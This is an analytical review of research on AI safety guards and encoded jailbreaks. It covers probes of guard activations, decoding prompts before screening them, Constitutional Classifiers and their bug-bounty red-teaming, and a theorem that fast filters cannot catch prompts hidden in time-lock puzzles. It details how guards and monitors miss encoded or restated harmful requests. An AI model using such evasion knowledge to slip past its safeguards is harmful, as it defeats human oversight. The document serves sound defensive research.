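Probes for harmfulness can also rely on familiar wording. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes that were at least 98% accurate on requests from the same collections as their training data. The probes were at most 43% accurate on harmful requests from two other collections, and they flagged 40% to 80% of a set of harmless questions with alarming vocabulary, such as how to kill a Python process (stop a running program).

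### What the controls removed

Zhang and colleagues added controls one at a time and counted the encodings for which the probe still passed:

| Control | Llama Guard 3 | WildGuard |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ordinary significance test | 17 of 19 | 12 of 19 |
| Matching for length | 6 | 7 |
| Minimum score | 4 | 4 |
| Testing on unfamiliar requests | 3 | 4 |

The ordinary test shuffles the "harmful" and "harmless" labels many times to see how well the probe would score by luck. Most of its acceptances were probably wrong. When the researchers asked the general-purpose models behind the guards to write out the encoded requests, Llama recovered none in 12 of the 19 encodings, and Mistral recovered none in 14. If the guards inherited these limits, Llama Guard could read at most seven encodings and WildGuard at most five, so at least ten of the test's 17 acceptances for Llama Guard and seven of its 12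 for WildGuard were false.

To control for length, the researchers shuffled labels only among requests of similar length. The shuffled versions kept any advantage that length gave, so the probe could outperform them only by using information other than length.

To count as evidence of decoding, a probe's score had to be two standard deviations above its average on encodings that the underlying models could not decode at all. This control removed the most dramatic result in the first analysis, in which Llama Guard seemed to decode 77 of 100 harmful requests in one cipher and block none. WildGuard had three similar results, of 66 to 76 requests. The underlying models could not decode any of these ciphers, so the probe was probably responding to superficial features. The researchers point out that a high decoding rate with no blocking is how a false positive would appear in this kind of study,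 and that it is also the most publishable finding.

For the last control in the table, they trained the probe on half the requests and tested it on encoded versions of the other half, averaging over 200 random splits. The highest score fell from 98.5% to 84.5%, where guessing would score 50%. The minimum score could not have shown that the probe was recognising familiar requests, because it can do so only if something distinctive about a request survives the encoding, and very little survives in the encodings that set the minimum.

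A guard might block an encoded prompt because of the sentence announcing the encoding, so the researchers ran a separate control in which they put that sentence in front of plain-text requests. They borrowed the idea from *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026), which examined a probe meant to detect whether a model was being tested. When Devbunova rewrote ordinary user questions in the format of exam questions, the probe misclassified 94.5% of them as tests. Training the probe on both formats for both categories reduced the error to 7.2%.

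With the announcement in front, WildGuard blocked 44 of 100 harmless requests in plain text but only 25 of 100 harmful requests in one of the surface encodings. Those 25 blocks could easily have been false alarms, so the researchers discarded that encoding's result, an apparent failure to act on 56 requests per 100. This left each guard with the same three encodings. Two were surface encodings, and the third only reordered the words, so the researchers treated it as a control.

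### Eight and seven prompts per hundred

In plain text, Llama Guard blocked 98 of 100 harmful requests and WildGuard blocked 99. In one surface encoding, they blocked 83 and 71. The researchers found a failure to act on 8 of the 100 encoded requests for Llama Guard and 7 for WildGuard. These figures had been 17 and 23 when the probe was trained on the same requests. In the other surface encoding, the failures to act were about 3 and 4 per 100, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero.

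Zhang and colleagues treat these figures as lower bounds, because a probe may miss content in a request it has never seen. But the probe also makes mistakes in the other direction. Its threshold marks a quarter of harmless requests as decoded harmful content. If a guard had recovered nothing from the harmful requests it passed, the probe would presumably mark about a quarter of those too. For Llama Guard in this encoding, that would be

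(100 − 83) × 0.25 ≈ 4.3 requests.

Here is the same calculation for all six results, per 100 harmful requests:

| Guard and encoding | Passed | Counted as failures to act | Expected from false alarms |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama Guard, main surface encoding | 17 | 8.1 | 4.3 |
| Llama Guard, other surface encoding | 8 | 3.3 | 2.0 |
| Llama Guard, word order | 35 | 5.0 | 8.8 |
| WildGuard, main surface encoding | 29 | 6.8 | 7.3 |
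| WildGuard, other surface encoding | 25 | 4.1 | 6.3 |
| WildGuard, word order | 27 | 2.7 | 6.8 |

WildGuard's 7 is about what false alarms alone would produce. Llama Guard's 8 is higher, but it varied from 2 to 16 across the random splits, a range that includes 4. The researchers acknowledge that the probe's errors concentrate in this category, yet they compare the results with zero, which is too easy a test. It seems doubtful that the study found individual prompts that WildGuard read and let through, and the case for Llama Guard is weak.

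The evidence about the requests as a group is stronger. In the main surface encoding, the probe ranked a harmful request above a harmless one about 77% of the time for each guard, compared with minimum scores of 71% and 66%. The guards' activations therefore carry some information about harm in encoded text, though it may come mostly from the requests that the guards blocked.

The guards do not seem to block prompts simply for looking encoded. In the main surface encoding, Llama Guard blocked 83 harmful requests and 29 harmless ones, and WildGuard blocked 71 and 23. Neither blocked more than 2 of 100 harmful requests in any of the twelve ciphers, which look much stranger. The researchers rely instead on the low number of requests "blocked without decoding", at most 1 per 100 for the six results above. This is weaker evidence because they used a looser threshold and a probe that had seen the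 requests. With the usual threshold and requests the probe had not seen, the count rose to between 7 and 26.

### What the probe cannot settle

How much the guards recover from the twelve ciphers has not been measured. They probably failed to read most of them, because the underlying models did badly when asked to decode them, but the probe cannot confirm this. It detects only information that a linear classifier can find at one layer and one position, and a guard might spread the content over several positions or represent it in a way that a linear classifier would miss.

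Even ordinary typing errors can hide information from a probe of this kind. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) trained one on Llama-3.1-8B to detect malicious prompts. With the threshold set to flag 1% of harmless prompts, it caught 97.4% of malicious ones. About three small errors per message, such as a wrong key or missing punctuation, reduced that to 85.4%. The researchers reversed nearly all of the loss by adding a short fixed text after the message and reading the activations there, so the information was still available a few words later.

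In another surface encoding, Llama Guard blocked 85 of 100 harmful requests and WildGuard blocked none. These verdicts alone don't show whether WildGuard failed to recover the requests' content or recovered it without blocking them. The probe can't settle the question because it failed the controls for both guards.

Where the probe does find harmful content, the guard may still not use it. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) studied this in BERT, a language model that predicts words from their context. A probe could tell with 85% accuracy from BERT's internal states whether a word began a phrase, compared with 59% for always giving the most common answer. But when the researchers removed this information, BERT predicted words just as well as before. Removing information about parts of speech cut its accuracy from 94% to 12%, while removing the same number of random directions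 cut it to 56%. This suggests that BERT was using the information about parts of speech at that stage but not the information about where phrases began, although both were present.

The equivalent test for a guard would be to remove the direction the probe found and see whether the verdict changes, which Zhang and colleagues name as their next step. Karne's related experiment shifted Qwen3Guard's activations towards blunt wording. When Karne removed the part of the shift that pointed towards harm, the guard still flagged 85% of the requests, compared with 26% without any shift. So something other than the measured harm signal drove part of the verdict, though the guard may also represent harm in other directions.

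Records of AI agents using tools provide a clearer case of information missing from a guard's verdict. *Agent Safety From Within* (Jiao and Anderson, 2026) compared pairs of records that differed only in the description of the tool the agent had called, a difference that made the action unsafe in one of them. Three guards' own scores identified the unsafe record no better than chance, but a direction in their activations identified it up to 94% of the time. The signal almost vanished when the researchers made the same edit to the description of a tool the agent never used, so the direction was not simply detecting the edit. Like the study of encodings, this one does not show how the guards reach their verdicts.

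A guard can be built directly on such signals, but so far the gains depend heavily on familiar data. Jiao and Anderson's linear probe averaged 80.7 out of 100 on six benchmarks, compared with 62.3 for the best existing open guard. On benchmarks left out of its training, the scores were 62.6 and 61.1. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026) reports that, in models that answer requests, probes at the end of a request detected harm about as well as classifiers that saw only its text.

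## Decoding a prompt before screening it

Whatever a guard may already hold internally, which Zhang and colleagues tried to measure, a developer can give it plain words to read by decoding the prompt first. The usual procedure is:

1. A language model restates the input in a sentence or two of plain language, under instructions not to answer it.
2. A guard screens the restatement and blocks the request if it looks harmful.
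3. In some versions the guard also screens the original input, and blocks the request if it flags either one.
4. If the guard flags nothing, the main model answers the original input.

If the input is the train problem written as an equation with its terms defined, the decoder should return the question, "When will the two trains meet?", and not the answer, "after two hours". A decoder that followed the instructions in its input would give attackers another model to exploit.

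The method in *Defending LLMs against Jailbreaking Attacks via Backtranslation* (2024) takes a model's reply and infers a plain prompt that could have produced it. If the model refuses the plain prompt, the method refuses the original too. *X-Guard* (2025) similarly translates each prompt into English before screening it.

### What fixed rules can decode

An ordinary program can do the decoding instead of a language model if it can recognise and reverse the encoding. *Reflex-Guard* (Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues, 2026) used pattern matching to find and decode text in one standard encoding. This added less than 0.1 milliseconds to a check that took about 38 milliseconds, and a small classifier then caught every encoded prompt in the test. The filter in *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026), which is for AI agents that use tools, reverses seven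 common encodings and then checks four versions of the text, including the original, against 93 rules.

Rules can also repair altered characters. In *Baszta* (2026), six kinds of alteration lowered a Polish safety classifier's score from 0.496 to 0.405. A program that reversed alterations before screening recovered about three quarters of the loss. It did not reverse the removal of accents from Polish letters, because the altered text no longer shows where the accents were.

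Decoders of this kind cannot recover requests written as mathematical problems or poems, because no fixed rule produced them that a decoder could reverse. Recovering the request takes interpretation. Some prompts have nothing to decode. Ahmed and colleagues tested requests embedded in ordinary-looking templates, and had to lower the classifier's blocking threshold from 0.25 to 0.03 to catch them, which risks blocking more harmless prompts.

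### Decoding and training in DecipherGuard

*DecipherGuard* combines a rule-based decoder with further training of Llama Guard 3. To test it, the researchers applied ten jailbreak methods to 1,879 harmful requests. Llama Guard blocked 81.64% of the requests in plain words and 57.48% of the altered versions. The full system blocked 94.05% of the altered versions in its test set. Only three of the ten methods encoded or translated the request, so the results for altered versions also cover other kinds of jailbreak.

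The researchers also tested the two parts of the system separately:

| System | Altered harmful prompts blocked |
|---|---:|
| Llama Guard 3 | 57.65% |
| With decoding | 76.23% |
| With further training | 92.31% |
| With both | 94.05% |

Decoding alone did well on the prompts it was meant for. If it made no difference to the other seven methods, its whole gain of 18.58 points came from three methods out of ten, for an average gain on those three of

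18.58 × 10 ÷ 3 ≈ 62 points.

Llama Guard alone had blocked about 13% of these prompts, so decoding would have raised the figure to about 75%. That is close to the 81.64% it blocked when the prompts were in plain words, which is about the most a decoder could be expected to achieve.

Once the guard had the further training, however, decoding added less than two points. Even if the trained guard blocked every prompt from the other seven methods, it must also have blocked at least

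(92.31 − 70) ÷ 0.3 ≈ 74%

of the encoded or translated prompts without any decoding. It may have learned to read them, but it may also have learned that encoded text is unsafe, since every training example was a jailbreak prompt with the label "unsafe". The full system wrongly flagged only 1.12% of 2,000 harmless requests, but all of those were in plain English. The researchers acknowledge that they did not test harmless encoded text, or encodings the system had not been built for.

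A guard trained on altered text can still wrongly flag harmless requests that have been altered. In *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026) trained a small guard on altered versions of both harmful and harmless requests, with no decoding step. It wrongly flagged 1.6% of harmless Russian requests in their original form and about 13% of altered ones, rising to 26% for the worst single alteration. Training on harmless altered text labelled as safe evidently does not remove the problem, although the guard might have done worse without it.

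### Success over a set of methods

DecipherGuard's 94.05% is an average over ten methods, but an attacker who fails with one method can try another. Suppose three methods each succeed on 10 of 100 requests:

| Method | Requests it succeeds on | Success rate |
|---|---|---:|
| A | 1 to 10 | 10% |
| B | 11 to 20 | 10% |
| C | 21 to 30 | 10% |
| Average per method | | 10% |
| At least one method | 1 to 30 | 30% |

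The average is 10%, but someone with all three methods can get answers to 30 of the requests. If the methods had all succeeded on the same ten requests, that person could get answers to only those ten. The average would still be 10%, so it doesn't show how much the methods overlap.

The same reasoning puts rough limits on DecipherGuard's result. The full system missed 23.67% of the prompts under one of the methods, so at least that share of requests could get past it in some form. The share could be at most about 60%, the sum of the ten miss rates. Both limits assume that the rates would hold if every request went through every method. A request that gets past the guard may still not produce a harmful answer, because the model may refuse it.

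Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Blind, Not Weak*, measured success over a whole set of methods. They put 100 HarmBench requests into eleven forms, five in text and six as images. The text forms included two restatements in mathematics or formal logic. The targets were two open models that can read images, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B. Five guards, two targets and three defences made 30 configurations. A request counts as broken if at least one of the eleven forms drew a harmful answer. Here are the results, averaged over the five guards:

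| Defence | Broken, Qwen | Broken, InternVL3 | Over-refusal, Qwen | Over-refusal, InternVL3 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 89% | 94% | 25.8% | 59.8% |
| Guard alone | 76.2% | 84.4% | 47.2% | 72.7% |
| Guard with decoding | 73.2% | 76.8% | 52.8% | 77.0% |
| Guard screening both versions | 52.6% | 59.2% | 69.7% | 83.3% |

Decoding helped much less here than in DecipherGuard. With the strongest guard that used decoding, attacks still succeeded on 68% of requests to Qwen and 70% to InternVL3. With the strongest guard that didn't, the rates were 66% and 82%, so decoding did not improve the best result on Qwen. Screening both the original and decoded prompts lowered the best rates to 43% and 49%.

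With decoding, one guard held the eleven methods to an average success rate of 11% on Qwen, but at least one of them succeeded on 68% of the requests. Across the configurations that the researchers analysed this way, the combined figure was between 3.3 and 6.8 times the average, and the gap tended to be widest for defences that did well against single methods. Another defence paraphrases a prompt several times and takes a vote among the replies. Doubling the number of paraphrases lowered its average from 23.5% to 22.0%, but the combined figure rose from 81% to 83%.

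The combined figure also picks up the judge's mistakes, as Souly and colleagues' best-of-37 scores probably did. With eleven replies per request, a judge that wrongly marked 1% of safe replies as harmful, independently each time, would make

1 − 0.99¹¹ ≈ 10%

of perfectly safe requests look broken. Adding methods to the set can also only raise the figure, so two studies with different sets are hard to compare. It still seems the better measure of what a determined attacker could do.

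One text method had a large influence on the results. With all eleven methods included, decoding produced no statistically significant improvement in any of the ten pairs of guard and target after correction for multiple comparisons, while screening the original prompt as well produced one in eight pairs. With that one method excluded, decoding produced a significant improvement in nine pairs and the extra screening in only two. The study therefore shows that decoding can help against most methods and still leave an attacker with one that works.

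### When the restatement loses the request

Perfect decoding would let a guard block most encoded requests. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, found that a guard blocked 28 to 30 of 100 encoded requests as sent, but 98 when they gave it the plain requests behind them. Real defenders don't have those plain requests, yet the researchers found published test code that supplies them to the defence by default, which can make a defence look far better than it is. In the most extreme case, one defence seemed to cut the attack success rate by 63 percentage points, but cut it by only 3 when it had to work from the input as sent.

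Decoders lose information in practice. If a crossword's answers spell out a question about pruning roses, the restatement "The user wants help with a crossword" is accurate but omits the question. Something similar happened in *Blind, Not Weak* with the text method that strongly influenced its results. The method places the request inside a larger task, and the restatement tended to describe the task. Guards blocked 97.4% of the requests in plain words and 43.4% in this form, but only 18% to 27% after decoding. For this method, decoding removed evidence that the guards had been using.

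Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DoubtProbe*, give a general version of the problem. Let *f*(*Q*) be a simplified version of an input *Q*. If two inputs differ in some important respect but

*f*(*Q*₁) = *f*(*Q*₂),

then nothing that works only from the simplified version can reliably recover the difference. A guard that sees only "help with a crossword" has to give the same verdict on every crossword, whatever the answers spell.

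Zhang and colleagues had a judge compare 2,200 restatements with the original requests to see how often the specific request was kept. For the text methods, it was kept in only 19% of cases for Qwen and 13% for InternVL3. For images, the figures were 61% and 83%.

Even a poor restatement can help a guard. For the two methods based on mathematics and logic, the restatements kept the specific request in only 12% to 44% of cases. Yet with decoding, the methods' average success rates fell from 32% to 14% and from 24% to 12%. The guard may need only the general topic to block a request. If so, it may also block harmless requests on the same topic.

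Neither model could restate any of the 100 requests written in a standard encoding, though a simple program could have decoded them exactly. This did little harm because these small models could hardly act on the encoded requests either. The result suggests using rules to decode standard encodings and a language model for everything else. Wei and colleagues' parity principle implies that a more capable target would also need a more capable decoder.

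Karne found that guards respond to blunt wording, so restating a prompt can leave a guard with weaker evidence even when the meaning survives. In the image tests, a direct transcription kept about 80% of the important words in the original request, compared with about 40% for a restatement.

A larger decoder did not clearly help. The researchers replaced the 7-billion-parameter decoder with a 70-billion-parameter one and tested it with two guards on nine of the eleven methods. Text methods succeeded on 16% of requests with one guard, up from 9%, and on 25% with the other, up from 14%, while the image results improved. Neither overall change was statistically significant, and the test left out the method that had caused the most trouble.

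### Treating the loss as a warning

DoubtProbe treats information lost when a prompt is restated as evidence against the prompt. One model turns the prompt into a structured outline, another rebuilds the prompt from the outline alone, and a third checks whether anything important is missing. A separate check looks for harmful intent in the original, and either check can block the request. With Qwen2.5-72B, the system lowered the average attack success rate over nine sets of prompts from 23.7% to 3.3% and refused 1.9% of harmless requests.

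This approach is clever and probably the most promising result here, but it needs a harder test. The harmless requests were ordinary instructions and questions that only looked suspicious. A harmless poem or logic puzzle might also lose a lot when reduced to an outline, and Yin and colleagues do not report how often the system would block one. Role-play prompts in ordinary language, which lose little in an outline, still succeeded 24.9% of the time.

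The comparisons with other defences also look doubtful. In this study, Llama Guard 3 led to the refusal of 83.4% of ordinary harmless instructions. DecipherGuard reports that the same guard wrongly flagged 0.13% of a similar set. A difference that large suggests an error in one study's setup, most likely this one's, since a guard that blocked five in six ordinary instructions would be useless.

### The cost to harmless requests

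In *Blind, Not Weak*, screening both versions of the prompt raised the share of harmless requests that were refused, with all five guards and on both models. With three of the guards, that share reached 83% to 85% on Qwen and 89% to 91% on InternVL3. Another guard refused only 35.5% of harmless requests on Qwen, but 49% of the harmful ones still succeeded.

The lowest share of broken requests in any of Zhang and colleagues' 30 configurations was 43%. They emphasise that none kept the share to 40% or less while keeping over-refusal under 70%, but this would be true whatever the over-refusal rate. They reached 30% by combining their defence with the one that paraphrases and votes, but over-refusal was 84%, and they tried the combination with only one guard and one target.

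These over-refusal rates do not predict rates in everyday use, because the harmless requests were chosen to look harmful. InternVL3 refused or avoided 59.8% of them even without a guard. In Zhang and colleagues' companion study, one guard blocked 78% of harmless requests chosen to be difficult but 13% of ordinary ones, and another blocked 10% and 1%. Blocking 13% of ordinary harmless requests would still annoy a lot of people, and that figure does not include any extra errors from decoding, because the requests were in plain text.

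Changing the decoder's instructions mostly traded one kind of error for the other. With three wordings that had the same meaning, attacks using nine of the methods still succeeded on 45%, 28% and 39% of requests, while over-refusal was 63.5%, 78.5% and 75.5%. Compared with the first wording, the second raised the share of harmful prompts the guard blocked by 13 percentage points, but also raised the share of harmless prompts it blocked by 23 points. Adjusting the guards' blocking thresholds led to a similar trade-off.

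These results come from two fairly small target models, and each result has a margin of error of eight to ten points. The main pattern held up in repeat tests on 100 new harmful requests. The full defence also took nearly twice as long as a guard alone. A developer might accept the delay more readily than the refusals, but the delay and the risk of refusal would apply to every request, including the great majority that nobody has encoded.

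## Classifiers that read the whole exchange, and the limits of cheap filters

A guard can work without a separate decoding step if its training covers enough kinds of restated text. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes guards trained this way, which Anthropic built to stop its Claude models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

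### From written rules to a classifier

The "constitution" is a list of rules in ordinary language that sets out which content is allowed and which is forbidden. The rules on chemistry, for instance, allow explanations of high-school chemistry and forbid help with acquiring restricted chemicals. Anthropic turned the rules into a classifier in four steps:

1. A language model without the usual refusals wrote requests for every category, then wrote harmful and harmless replies.
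2. Automated tools varied these examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and applying known jailbreak methods.
3. Another model read descriptions of jailbreak methods and produced new attacks.
4. The researchers added ordinary harmless text and fine-tuned language models to tell the harmful examples from the harmless ones.

The second step tries to fix mismatched generalisation in the guard directly, and using more kinds of variation generally improved the results. It covered harmless examples as well as harmful ones, whereas every altered prompt in DecipherGuard's training was unsafe. However, Anthropic also trained the classifier to block prompts that try to set up a coded conversation, which presumably catches some harmless puzzles.

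The 2025 system had separate input and output guards. After each token of the model's reply, the output guard estimated how likely the complete reply was to be harmful and stopped the reply if the estimate passed a threshold.

### Three thousand hours of attacks

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and about 183 actively took part. Their goal was to find a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on nearly every question in a subject. They tried to get answers to ten forbidden questions, with rewards of up to $15,000 per report. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail that an unguarded model gave.

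A simplified version of the researchers' own reasoning shows why they concentrated on universal jailbreaks. Suppose a project has ten steps, and an attacker has a 60% chance of getting the details of each. The chance of getting all ten is

0.6¹⁰ ≈ 0.6%.

This assumes that the steps are independent and that the attacker cannot fill gaps from other sources, so the real protection would be weaker. A universal jailbreak would remove almost all of it.

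The participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on the task (plausible range 3,242 to 7,417). None of their 113 reports answered all ten questions, although nine answered more than six. When the researchers required as much detail as an unguarded model gave, no report answered more than five. Many of the better scores came from replies that earned points by being long, so the scores may overstate how useful the answers were.

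The prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, too much for a usable product. Sharma and colleagues then built an improved version for chemical weapons and tested it with automated attacks, including 5,681 that used methods absent from its training. The model refused over 95% of those 5,681 attacks with the classifiers and 14% without them. The classifiers raised the refusal rate on 5,000 real conversations by 0.38 percentage points and increased the computation needed by 23.7%.

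So the human testers attacked a prototype that nobody could have deployed, rather than the system with the low refusal rate. Sharma and colleagues partly addressed this by applying the improved method to the prototype's subjects and replaying a sample of the testers' prompts. Fewer attacks succeeded than against the prototype, and the system refused about 1.74% of traffic. But the testers had designed those prompts for the prototype and had no chance to adapt them. According to Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a bug bounty on the first generation produced one universal jailbreak, presumably in a later round.

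### Why the guard needs both halves

Suppose Ana tells a model that "watering the tomatoes" will mean holding Ben's surprise party. The model replies that she should water the tomatoes at seven, once Ben has left for football. A classifier that reads only the reply will find gardening advice, while one that reads only the prompt can detect the party but not what the model will reveal about it.

Further testing of the 2025 design showed that judging prompts and replies separately left this kind of gap. Cunningham and colleagues therefore replaced the input and output guards with an exchange classifier, which checks the prompt first, then checks the reply in batches as the model writes it, with the prompt as context. They used an ordinary input classifier with no special training, but it needed 50% more compute than the older system. Two later versions reduced the compute by using a lightweight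 first check to decide which exchanges needed a more intensive one.

Human testers attacked all four systems. The table counts an attack as serious if it answered more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model:

| System | Serious attacks found | Test queries | Relative cost | Real traffic refused |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Separate input and output guards | 13 | 695,000 | 100% | 0.073% |
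| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two exchange classifiers in stages | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The final system had the lowest rate of serious attacks, at 0.005 per thousand queries, compared with 0.019 for the separate guards. But that rate is based on only one attack in 198,000 queries. At the separate guards' rate, the same number of queries would have produced about 3.7 serious attacks on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. Pooling the three systems that read the whole exchange gives better evidence, with 8 serious attacks in 993,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the separate guards. Even this comparison is rough, because Anthropic changed the protected model, half of the questions and the bounty rules along the way.

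Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system. They found no attack that got the model to answer all eight questions at half the detail of an unguarded model, though four attacks had done this against the separate guards. Experts outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for the third system in the table, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

In *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reported an automated attack that succeeded against Constitutional Classifiers. Anthropic responded with new countermeasures, and UK AISI advised developers to monitor patterns across many requests. The same attack reduced models' ability very little in Zhu and colleagues' tests.

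Fixed methods seem to do much worse against the best-defended products. In July 2026, *AI Security Leaderboard* tested 1,000 random combinations of known methods and 500 chosen by experts. It counted a combination as universal if more than 75% of requests in at least one dangerous subject succeeded. It found no universal combinations for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, but the random combinations alone included 63 for Grok 4.5 and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The test compared whole products, so it does not show which layer stopped the attacks. It also left out methods that adapt to a model's responses.

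### A cheap first look

The first stage of Anthropic's final system is a linear probe on the activations of the model it protects. The model has already computed these activations, so the probe adds very little computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on every layer of a 27-billion-parameter open model would need about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate guard model with 4 billion parameters.

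If the probe's score is high enough, a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange as well, and the system combines the two:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

Many false alarms from the probe are acceptable because each one leads only to a second check. Anthropic ran the system in the background on a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic. Out of every 10,000 exchanges, the probe sent about 550 to the second check, and the system marked about 5 for refusal.

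It is hard to train a probe to judge a reply while it is still being written, because each label covers a whole exchange and the harm may start only near the end. If every token counted equally, training would penalise the probe for giving a low score to the harmless opening of a harmful exchange. The researchers gave more weight to the tokens that the probe scored as most harmful, and averaged its scores over 16 tokens so that a single odd word would not trigger it. Leaving out either step let more attacks through.

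On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier testing, the probe did nearly as well as the Haiku classifier, and the two together did better than either alone. They tended to make different mistakes, which is the main reason to combine them. The researchers chose the weights for combining them on the same exchanges they used to score the combination, but equal weights did almost as well.

Anthropic describes the refusal rate of 0.05% as an 87% drop from the original classifiers. The 87% figure is based on the 0.38-point rise from 2025, which came from a different sample and a different system. In Cunningham and colleagues' own comparison, the rate fell by about a third, from 0.073% to 0.050%, and the two intermediate systems had lower rates than the final one. The reduction in computing is much more convincing. The final system needs less than a fortieth of the computing used by the single exchange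 classifier, and Anthropic estimates that it adds roughly 1% to the computing needed for Claude Opus 4 traffic.

A low average rate of false alarms can also hide a higher rate for chemists and biologists. The 2025 classifiers raised refusals more noticeably on chemistry questions than on general traffic, and the 2026 probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% in August 2026 to reduce false alarms. The model still blocked work with both peaceful and dangerous uses, such as virology and toxicology.

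### Are probes harder to fool?

Anthropic argues that an attacker can trick a model into giving a bad answer much more easily than they can manipulate its internal representations. Google DeepMind's experience gives some reason to doubt this. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect cyberattack requests sent to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The best probes did about as well as a full Gemini model instructed to do the same job, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Passing the 8% of prompts with the least clear scores to the full model reduced errors further, though the margins of error were wide.

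The probes did badly on inputs much longer than those in their training until the researchers redesigned them. Even then, the new techniques did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapted to the defence. Google has deployed probes in Gemini anyway, which seems reasonable because they need so little compute.

A newer probe from Reflection AI keeps a running memory of the conversation. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) reports that it caught 93.1% of harmful passages in records of AI agents at work, compared with 72.7% for a separate language model that read the text, when both were set to flag at most 5% of a set of difficult harmless records. The probe reduced the protected model's output speed by 0.6%, with one extra processor.

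Some of that advantage probably comes from training, since the probe was trained on labels produced by the same process as the test labels and the text monitor apparently was not. In a replay of earlier attacks on the protected model, the probe reduced the estimated success rate from 8.27% to 0.56%. The attackers could not change these attacks in response to the probe, so the result does not show how well it would work against adaptive attackers.

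### A theorem about faster filters

Most guards cost much less to run than the model they protect. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, proved that this difference can leave a gap that no improvement in the filter will close. They published a revised version as *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (2026). The main theorem concerns a filter that screens prompts without access to the model's internals, and it has three assumptions:

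- **Time-lock puzzles exist.** Someone can quickly seal a message in such a puzzle, but nobody else can open it without a set amount of computing time, even with many computers working at once. Cryptographers have had candidates since 1996, but no proof that any of them is secure.
- **Innocent prompts are varied.** If users only ever sent one of ten questions, a filter could keep a list of them and block everything else.
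- **The filter runs much faster than the model.**

Under these assumptions, there is a model, and a way of producing harmful prompts for it, such that no fast filter can distinguish those prompts from innocent ones. For any such filter,

chance of blocking a hidden harmful prompt ≈ chance of blocking an innocent prompt.

A filter that wrongly blocks 1% of harmless prompts would therefore catch only about 1% of the hidden harmful ones. To catch them all, it would have to block nearly every prompt.

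The proof relies on the fact that a reader with more computing time can uncover messages that a reader with less time cannot. Suppose two people receive the same letter, and its real message takes half an hour of calculation to uncover, with no shortcuts. A person with an hour can read it, but a person with a minute cannot. The second person might still throw away any letter that looked like a puzzle, so the proof also has to show that the hidden message can pass for an ordinary prompt, which is possible because innocent prompts are so varied.

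This proof about computing time resembles the parity principle that Wei and colleagues proposed in 2023, though theirs was a general argument about sophistication.

### What follows for real systems

The theorem shows that such a model exists, since the researchers built one for the proof, but not that Claude or Gemini is one. In 2025 Ball and colleagues acknowledged that the model's behaviour may be contrived, but they gave two reasons to take the result seriously. First, an outside body that cannot inspect a model needs a filter that works for any model. Second, flaws that seemed theoretical have caused real losses before, as in 2016, when thieves used one to steal more than $60 million from Ethereum contracts.

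The first reason is a good one for a regulator that does not trust the company it is dealing with, but it is weaker for Anthropic, which trains both the model and the guard and can look inside both.

The theorem also does not show how common such prompts are in practice. It does not seem to explain most of the failures in studies of mathematics and verse. Karne's guard missed indirect requests in plain English, which it had ample computing time to process, and further training fixed much of the problem. Better training can help with failures like these, though it can never guarantee that a fast filter will catch everything.

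Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) presents the result as a rule that jailbreaks will always exist if safety gets fewer computing resources than capability. Ball and colleagues likewise conclude in their 2026 version that the resources invested in safety must at least match those invested in capability. This goes further than the theorem, which compares the time a filter and a model spend on a prompt, not research budgets.

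The theorem also does not cover a filter as strong as the model. Ball and colleagues ask why anyone would keep the original model if they had an equally capable filter. One answer is that a filter only has to classify text, so a developer can train a copy of the model for that narrower job. Anthropic's 2025 prototype did this, guarding Claude 3.5 Sonnet with classifiers fine-tuned from the same model. Sharma and colleagues also found that larger classifiers were more robust. But even a classifier as large as the model may spend less time on a prompt, because it may classify the prompt immediately while the model works on it for thousands of tokens. Decoding a prompt before screening it has the same limit if the decoder has much less time than the model.

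If the first stage of a staged system is a fast outside filter, a hidden prompt looks harmless to it and never reaches the stronger second stage. A probe inside the model avoids this problem in principle, because it reads the model's activations. If the model solves the puzzle, the message has to pass through those activations at some point, so the probe does not have to solve the puzzle itself. The theorem about outside filters does not rule out such a probe, and Ball and colleagues conclude that safety requires access to a model's internals.

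Even with access to a model's activations, a probe can miss a message if the message takes a form the probe cannot detect, or if the probe stops checking before the model has finished working. Kramár and colleagues' probes checked only the input, so they could miss a message that the model recovered later.

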